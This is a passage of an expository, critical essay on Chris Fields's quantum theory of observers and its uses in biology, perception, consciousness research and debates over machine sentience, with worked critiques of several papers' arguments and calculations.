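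In the quantum version by Fields and colleagues, the holographic screen replaces the Markov blanket, and separability replaces statistical independence. Reading a qubit corresponds to sensing and setting one corresponds to acting, so each action by *A* is a sensation for *B*. This version does not require objective randomness or a background of space and time.

Friston's formula does not carry over directly, because the theory places no constraints on the internal states of *A* and *B*. The authors instead compare two tables of probabilities, known as Markov kernels, that give the chance of each possible next reading given the previous ones. For each group of bits *X* that a reference frame reads, the prediction error at step *k* is

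*Er<sub>X</sub>*(*k*) = *d*(*M<sub>X</sub><sup>A</sup>*(*k*), *M<sub>X</sub>*(*k*)),

where *M<sub>X</sub><sup>A</sup>* is *A*'s table, *M<sub>X</sub>* is the correct one and *d* is the distance between them. *A*'s table is its generative model, the model of its surroundings that its internal states encode. The quantum principle states that any system acts so as to minimise this error for every reference frame it can use. If a 1 follows a 0 nine times in ten, and *A*'s table gives the chance as six in ten, *A* can reduce the error by learning. It can also reduce noise by bringing its reference frames into line with *B*'s. The error need not fall at every step, since a system may have to explore unfamiliar conditions in order to learn.

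The authors then consider what would happen if the error fell to zero. They argue that *A* could predict *B* perfectly only by having an exact copy of *B*'s reference frame, because no finite string of bits can specify the frame. But under quantum theory no one can copy an unknown quantum state, so *A* could not hold such a copy and remain separate from *B*. The two would have to be entangled. The authors compare this to a photon, which ceases to exist as a separate thing when an atom absorbs it. In the classical version, a perfect predictor would move in step with its surroundings but remain distinct from them.

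Unitarity is the rule that an isolated quantum system evolves without losing information. According to Fields and colleagues, unitarity, like the free energy principle, drives interacting systems towards entanglement over time, so they call the two "asymptotically equivalent".

The equivalence is weaker than that phrase suggests, because two principles that lead to the same end state may still differ in everything they imply along the way. Unitary evolution also does not always lead to lasting entanglement. Two isolated spins with a steady interaction can cycle endlessly between entangled and separable states, although large systems with complicated interactions usually become highly entangled and stay that way. The step from perfect prediction to copying is also a problem, because the error compares probabilities, and *A* can have the right probabilities without copying anything. For example,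 if *B* sets a bit to 0 or 1 with equal chance, *A* can achieve zero error by assigning a probability of one half to each value, and *A* and *B* can remain separable.

### Whether anyone can test it

Fields and colleagues state that every quantum system must obey the free energy principle, and that systems with no significant internal processing obey it trivially. Any behaviour that counted as evidence against the principle would therefore also be evidence against quantum theory.

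The philosopher Kathryn Nave criticises the free energy principle on biological grounds in *A Drive to Survive* (2025). She argues that Friston's mathematics assumes a system that keeps returning to a stable set of states. Organisms constantly break down and rebuild their own parts, and she thinks their purposes come from this process. If so, a principle that covers every kind of stable object would miss what is distinctive about life. The quantum version is even more general, so it is more vulnerable to this criticism.

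Friston usually replies that the principle resembles the principle of least action in mechanics, which nobody expects to falsify on its own. Fields and colleagues also describe the free energy principle as a least-action principle. Scientists can test the models they build with it, such as a model of how a particular animal searches for food. This is a reasonable defence of using the principle, but successful models are then evidence mainly for their specific assumptions. In mechanics, a physicist who specifies the forces on a planet can calculate its orbit. The quantum theory of observers would need a comparable specification of a system's reference frames, and Fields and colleagues argue that no general method can determine which frames a system has.

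They do suggest testing for violations of the Bell and Leggett–Garg inequalities, and expect well-designed experiments to find them in large biological systems under ordinary conditions. Bell inequalities limit the correlations between separate systems that are not entangled. Leggett–Garg inequalities set similar limits for measurements of one system at different times. A convincing Bell violation in an organism would be a major discovery about biology, but it would not show that the organism minimises prediction error. Leggett–Garg violations are harder to interpret because an ordinary disturbance can also cause them. For example, answering one question may change a person's answer to the next, which may violate the inequality without any entanglement.

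### Limits on observers

The same formalism also yields limits on what observers can find out. In a 2024 paper on self-knowledge, Fields and colleagues prove as their main theorem that a system cannot use a reference frame to determine the size or complete behaviour of that frame or any other, whether its own or another system's. A frame normally needs more bits to operate than it reads, so it cannot read enough bits to count its own parts. One component of a system, such as an executive module in a brain, therefore cannot fully determine or precisely control what another component does.

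One of the authors' examples is an artificial neural network in training. A control bit switches it between processing data and adjusting its connections. No part of the network has access to its overall design or to the function it computes, so the authors conclude that it cannot represent which mode it is in. The network does lack direct access to its mode, but it could still infer its likely mode if its training data looked different from its ordinary inputs.

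The theorem limits what a system can discover about itself by observation, not what it can contain. A program can print its own complete code, for example. Fields and colleagues allow for something similar when they accept that a system can learn a model of itself under supervision from its environment. They are less careful when they call self-knowledge "fundamentally confabulatory", because an incomplete model that a system cannot check may still be accurate.

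In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that a referee with modest computing power could check solutions to the halting problem by questioning two players with unlimited computing power. The players share entangled particles but cannot communicate. In *Whether a quantum computation employs nonlocal resources is operationally undecidable*, Fields, Glazebrook and colleagues (2025) ask whether the referee could know that there really are two independent players.

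The referee can combine the players' answers into a score that cannot exceed 2 without entanglement and can reach about 2.83 with it. A score of 2 or less leaves open whether the players share entanglement. A higher score shows that they do, but not whether they are two separate players with an entangled pair or two parts of a single quantum computer. The authors conclude that any claim to have solved an undecidable problem this way is circular. They argue similarly that the referee cannot tell whether a computer is using closed timelike curves, hypothetical paths through spacetime that lead back to their own past.

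The answers alone cannot certify that the players are independent. However, Fields and colleagues require the players to be unentangled apart from the pair they share, whereas Ji's theorem allows any amount of entanglement and forbids only communication. In a laboratory, physicists can rule out communication by placing the players too far apart for light to travel between them in time, although this relies on assumptions about space and the equipment. The word "undecidable" is also misleading, as it was in the quantum version of the frame problem, because the referee lacks information and the proof does not show that an algorithm with full information would fail.

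*Distributed Information and Computation in Generic Quantum Systems* (Fields and Glazebrook, 2025) is a book that brings together much of this work for advanced undergraduates and above. According to the chapter list on Kriso, an online bookshop, it begins with generic quantum systems and the category theory of information flow. Later chapters cover the quantum free energy principle, contextuality and interactions among several agents. The last chapter is called "How Much of Neuroscience is just Physics?"

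## Cells, perception and machines: applications and public views

Fields has applied his theory of observers to biology, mainly with Levin. They want a scale-free account of cognition, one that takes the same form for a molecule, a cell and an ecosystem. In his interview with hbarjournal, Fields warned against ranking such systems by intelligence. He said a cell would be "really dumb" in his environment, but he would be just as dumb in the cell's, where the messages are chemical, electrical and mechanical.

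### The energy budget of a cell

Biologists normally assume that every protein in a cell has a definite shape and position at each moment, whether or not anyone observes it. Fields and Levin (2021), in *Metabolic limits on classical information processing by biological cells*, asked whether a cell has enough energy for all its proteins to have such definite states. By Landauer's principle, a cell's power consumption limits how many bits it can record per second.

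An average human cell uses about 1.5 picowatts (trillionths of a watt), enough for 500 million bits a second at 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules each. Fields and Levin allowed 1,000 bits for the shape of a typical protein, or 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits for all the cell's proteins. For location, they divided the cell's volume by a protein's and got 8 × 10<sup>10</sup>. Multiplying the two numbers gave 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> bits. At 500 million bits a second, the cell would need about ten million years to update that description once. Cells typically exchange signals on a scale of milliseconds. For a thousand updates a second, Fields and Levin put the shortfall at a factor of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup>, depending on the type of cell.

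The multiplication is a mistake, because when two properties are independent, their numbers of possible states multiply but their numbers of bits add. Three coins have eight possible states and take three bits to describe, and two more coins have four states and take two bits. Together, the five coins have 32 states and take five bits, not the six that multiplying would give. The table shows how much difference this makes for four kinds of cell, using the paper's figures.

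| Cell | Bits for shape | Bits for location | Affordable bits per second | One update if the bits multiply | One update if the bits add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteobacterium | 2.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 6.7 million | 440 years | 7 minutes |
| Amoeba | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 3,300 billion | 190 million years | 5 minutes |
| Average human cell | 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 0.5 billion | 10 million years | 70 minutes |
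| Human cortical neuron | 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 250 billion | 20,000 years | 8 seconds |

After the correction, a cortical neuron still falls short by a factor of about 8,000 at a thousand updates a second, and an average human cell by a factor of about 4 million. Fields and Levin also point out that none of these cells could update the shapes alone once a second.

This smaller gap depends on the assumption that a cell must spend energy on every bit on every cycle, whether or not the bit changes. The paper compares the cell to a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory running at 2.3 gigahertz, which by this rule would need at least 1.7 watts. But a computer does not rewrite its whole memory on every cycle, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, not for keeping it. Proteins do change shape constantly, but the surrounding water supplies the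 energy for most of this movement as heat and then reabsorbs it, so the cell's metabolism does not have to provide it.

Fields and Levin concluded that classical information exists only at the cell membrane and at the boundaries between compartments inside the cell. They suggest that the cell's chemistry stays quantum-coherent everywhere else and processes information there without using energy. They support this with a second estimate, based on the 100,000 to a million proteins that span the outer membrane of a typical human cell. If each protein records one bit per millisecond, the total is close to the 500,000 bits per millisecond that the cell's energy supply allows. The match is suggestive, but it rests on a rough protein count and an arbitrary figure of one bit per protein.

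### Warm, wet cells and a test

The standard objection to quantum coherence in cells is that cells are warm and wet, so collisions with surrounding molecules destroy coherence almost at once. The physicist Max Tegmark argued this in 2000 against Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's proposal that protein filaments in neurons work as quantum computers. Fields and Levin got similar results using a standard formula. A protein's position, to within a nanometre, loses coherence in about 6 × 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds, and its shape in roughly a femtosecond (10<sup>−15</sup> seconds).

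They reply that the formula assumes rare, independent collisions, whereas a cell is crowded and water forms ordered layers around its proteins. They add that the whole interior could become classical only if something carried the coherence out of the cell, and that the standard models do not explain how this happens.

The first reply is reasonable, but the formula would have to be wrong by a factor of about a trillion for a protein's shape to stay coherent for a millisecond. The second sets a stricter condition than decoherence requires. A protein behaves classically once it is entangled with so many water molecules that no practical measurement could reveal its quantum behaviour, and those molecules can stay inside the cell. Decoherence also needs no power supply. Warm surroundings destroy coherence on their own, which is why engineers cool many kinds of quantum computer. A cell's energy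 budget is therefore weak evidence about whether its interior is coherent.

An experiment could still show that Fields and Levin are right. They predict that the interiors of two daughter cells may remain entangled for some time after the parent cell divides. They suggest disturbing a signalling pathway in one daughter and looking for an effect on the other, isolated cell. Quantum theory rules out the simplest version of this test, because nothing done to one of two entangled systems changes the other's results, taken alone, and entanglement appears only in the correlations between the two. Experimenters would have to choose at random between two treatments for each cell, record a yes-or-no response, and repeat this with many pairs to see whether the results violate a Bell inequality.

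Sister cells inherit the same molecules and can even move in mirror-image patterns, so ordinary correlations between them would not be enough. A violation would rule out shared inheritance as the explanation if the cells could not signal to each other. A negative result would be less informative, because the treatments might have missed the entangled part of the cell. Fields and Levin knew of no such experiment in 2021.

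### Evolution and true perception

Fields's work with Hoffman concerns what an observer can learn through its boundary. Hoffman's interface theory holds that perception evolved to guide useful action and need not resemble the world, much as a desktop icon does not resemble the file it opens. Hoffman and the mathematician Chetan Prakash also described perceivers as "conscious agents". Each is a loop in which the world affects the agent's experience, the agent chooses an action based on that experience, and the action changes the world, with a table of probabilities for each step. In 2018 Fields, Hoffman, Prakash and Manish Singh published a formal analysis of networks of these agents and applied it to cognition. The mathematics would describe an unconscious control system equally well, so calling the agents conscious is an additional assumption.

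Many scientists think perception must be broadly accurate because ancestors who saw the world correctly survived more often. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) examined this argument mathematically. It represented natural selection by a payoff function, *f*: *W* → *V*, which assigns a fitness value in *V* to each state of the world in *W*. The function depends on the organism, its condition and what it is doing. Eucalyptus leaves feed a hungry koala but poison a hungry person, and they help neither to find a mate.

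The paper defines "true" or veridical perception as perception that preserves a structure in the world. For example, a sound with a greater amplitude than another should also sound louder. A mapping that preserves structure is called a homomorphism. Selection acts on perception through payoffs, so the paper examines how likely a payoff function is to be a homomorphism.

Prakash and colleagues answered by counting the possible payoff functions. If a resource comes in ten amounts and there are ten levels of payoff, there are ten billion possible functions. Only 92,378 of them, about one in 108,000, never give a larger amount a lower payoff. They proved that this fraction goes to zero as the numbers of states and payoffs grow, and proved the same for three other kinds of structure, which matter for perceiving rearrangements, rotations and probabilities. They concluded that natural selection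 almost surely makes perceptions of these structures non-veridical.

The count treats every possible payoff function as equally likely. Real payoffs depend on chemistry and physics, and slightly different amounts of food usually have similar effects. The problem remains, because many realistic payoffs rise and then fall, as with oxygen, which is harmful in amounts that are too small or too large.

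The step from payoffs to perception is weaker. Prakash and colleagues imagine a creature that sees only two shades and does best with a medium amount of food. If it sees large amounts as light grey and smaller amounts as dark grey, it cannot pick out the medium amount. If it sees medium amounts as light grey and all others as dark grey, it eats well but cannot tell a lot from a little. With a third shade, it could see small, medium and large amounts in the correct order and still know where to eat. The theorem therefore shows that selection under a single payoff function usually does not favour true perception. Selection works against true perception in the example only because the creature has too few shades.

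*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, which Fields also co-wrote, compares a strategy that first estimates the true state of the world with one that only maximises expected payoff. The second does consistently better, and its advantage grows with the number of possible perceptions. The first can go wrong when it acts only on the most probable state. Suppose a berry has a 60% chance of being food, which gains an animal 2 points, and a 40% chance of being poison, which loses it 10. An animal that settles on "food" eats the berry and loses 2.8 points on average. An animal that maximises expected payoff would leave it alone, but so would one that accurately tracked both probabilities. The result therefore counts more against acting on a best guess than against representing the world accurately.

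### Many tasks, one set of senses

A more serious objection is that animals use the same senses for many purposes. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, traces it to a 2015 paper by Anderson and to 2022 simulations by Berke and colleagues. Anderson argued that an animal that perceives only how good its oxygen level is can tell that something is wrong but not whether it needs more or less oxygen. In the simulations, organisms with fixed perception and several tasks did best when they perceived the world accurately.

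Dalla Riva turns this into a theorem. Perception sorts the states of the world into groups that the animal cannot tell apart. Putting states *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> in the same group has a cost that depends on

*σ*<sup>2</sup>(*w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>) = E[(*f*(*w*<sub>1</sub>) − *f*(*w*<sub>2</sub>))<sup>2</sup>],

where E is the average over all the animal's tasks, weighted by their importance. Suppose that low and high oxygen are equally bad for resting but call for opposite movements, and that the two tasks matter equally. If both states have a value of 0 for resting, and values of 1 and 0 for moving upwards, the average is 0.5. Merging the states would cost nothing if the animal only rested, but with both tasks it has a cost. The best fixed form of perception therefore keeps apart every pair of states that some task distinguishes, as far as the animal's capacity allows.

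Hoffman and Singh had considered this possibility in 2012. They saw no principled reason why serving many fitness functions should make perception more truthful, but left the question open pending detailed models. Dalla Riva's theorem contradicts their view, assuming that perception is fixed across tasks. If an animal's senses adjusted fully to each task, the interface strategy could still win. Prakash and colleagues also give each organism many payoff functions, one for every combination of condition and action, but they prove their theorems for one function at a time.

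For animals with varied lives, Dalla Riva's result makes Hoffman's stronger conclusion, that perception generally fails to preserve the world's structure, much harder to defend. The result does not show that these animals perceive the world exactly as it is, because they can evolve without perceiving differences that never affect their fitness.

### Interface, blanket and screen

Fields told hbarjournal that Hoffman's interface is "essentially the same" as Friston's Markov blanket and the holographic screen. In all three, a system has access only to what appears at its boundary and must infer the rest. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues, 2023), which Fields co-wrote, explains why the blanket and the screen are alike. If the boundary carries everything that each side can learn about the other, it separates their states as a Markov blanket does. Conversely,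 a blanket that all influences must cross can serve as a screen.

This is a good reason to use the same mathematics for all three, but the theories make different claims. Hoffman says that what appears on the interface need not resemble what lies behind it, which does not follow from the existence of a boundary. A thermometer, for example, gives access to the weather through a single reading, and its readings preserve the order of temperatures. Ramstead and colleagues even expect a system's internal states, taken as a whole, to correspond in structure to the states outside.

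### The inner screen and consciousness

The inner screen model applies the idea of a boundary to the inside of the brain. It builds on a 2021 proposal by Fields, Glazebrook and Levin that any conscious system with even a short-term memory must have at least two parts that communicate across an internal boundary. Ramstead and colleagues describe the brain as a nested set of such boundaries, around synapses, neurons, circuits and whole regions. Most of what crosses these boundaries never becomes conscious, so they needed a way to identify the boundaries that matter for consciousness.

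They chose action, arguing that an internal boundary supports consciousness if the system behind it can change how other parts of the brain affect one another, as attention does. Their example is that people can feel their breathing by attending to it, but most people usually cannot feel their heartbeat this way.

The model's main claim is that every conscious system has an innermost screen, with no further boundaries among the states behind it. In the human brain, the authors identify the screen's active side with groups of cells in the brainstem that release chemicals such as noradrenaline and regulate arousal. The cortex supplies much of what a person is conscious of, while the brainstem controls attention to it. They predict that the contents of experience come together in a particular place in the brain, which they knew would surprise theorists who reject such an inner "theatre".

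Brainstem activity changes with sleep and arousal, but scientists knew this before the model, and Solms's theory of consciousness also gives the brainstem a central role. The requirement that the innermost screen have no boundaries behind it is also hard to apply, because every neuron in the model has a Markov blanket. A group of neurons can be indivisible only at a chosen scale, so the model needs a rule for choosing that scale before anyone can look for the screen.

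Fields, Albarracin and colleagues (2025) extended the model to imagination in *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* They start from the idea that a system experiences whatever its surroundings write on its boundary. This leaves out silent speech and mental images, which come from inside, so the paper adds an inner screen between the outer boundary and the reference frames that interpret what appears there, with gates between the boundary and this screen. The system perceives the outside world when the gates are open, and only the effects of its own actions on the inner screen when they are closed. Some gates can be open while others are closed, as when a driver watches the road and talks silently to herself.

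The paper also explains how people can surprise themselves. An executive system decides what to imagine, but it has only a rough model of the reference frames that carry this out, so it cannot fully predict the result. Without the inner screen, an agent could still plan, but would experience the steps only if it spoke them aloud or wrote them down. The paper suggests that people with aphantasia, who have little or no mental imagery, are closer to this simpler design, which would explain how they can behave normally without a rich inner life.

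The 2025 model makes a clearer prediction than the first, namely that imagination and perception use the same pathways and concepts. Evidence that they use separate ones would count against the model, but evidence of sharing would support it only weakly, because other theories of mental imagery also expect overlap. The authors concede that a direct test may not be feasible, since brain scans show which pathways are active but not where the brain encodes the contents of experience.

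In 2023 the authors placed the screen, which holds the contents of consciousness, at a deep boundary that they compared to the "global workspace" of another theory. In the 2025 sequel they moved it as close as possible to the brain's sensory edge and rejected models that put it at the boundary of the executive system. This change followed from the assumption that imagination and perception share reference frames, so the general theory leaves the screen's location largely open. In the sequel, the brainstem still helps determine whether a person is conscious at all.

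### Artificial intelligence and machine sentience

The 2025 model does not require a brain. Fields and his co-authors say that software interfaces could serve as the boundaries in an artificial system, and that many kinds of computation could do the processing.

Fields has also written about the history of arguments over AI. He published *Great Philosophical Objections to Artificial Intelligence* with Dietrich and three other co-authors in 2021. The same group's 2022 article on the "AI Wars" identifies four main conflicts between 1950 and 2000, over whether AI was a coherent goal, what architecture a thinking machine needs, how its symbols could have meaning, and the frame problem. The group writes that arguments about consciousness and ethics have largely replaced these conflicts since then.

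Fields gave his broadest assessment of AI in the hbarjournal interview, published by November 2025. He compared its arrival to the acquisition of language and said it might change people about as much, because people have always extended their abilities with outside resources such as writing. Computers already have better memory and faster communication than people, and he thought they might help produce theories and tests that people could not devise alone. He did not discuss AI risk, alignment or regulation in that interview or in his conversation with Solms on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast.

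That recording is undated but probably from 2022, because Solms mentions recent news about LaMDA, the Google chatbot that an engineer called sentient in June of that year. Solms was building an artificial agent that had to find air and energy in a virtual world and rest to repair damage. He believed such an agent would have simple feelings, and he asked Fields whether engineering consciousness was the best way to show their ideas were right. Fields thought the strategy worth pursuing, but said the machine's makers would still have to convince other people that it had the experiences they claimed. He said an equally plausible route was for people to convince themselves that they had already built such a machine, and he expected the solution to be "generational, not argumentative".

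His physics gives him a reason to expect this, because if an observer can see only the boundary of another system, it cannot directly observe what that system experiences. The same limit applies to other people, but they have similar bodies and a shared evolutionary history, so it is much safer to infer experience in them than in a machine. Younger people may well accept machine sentience more readily, as Solms thought they already did. But that could be because they grow up talking to machines, and such familiarity would not be evidence that the machines feel anything.
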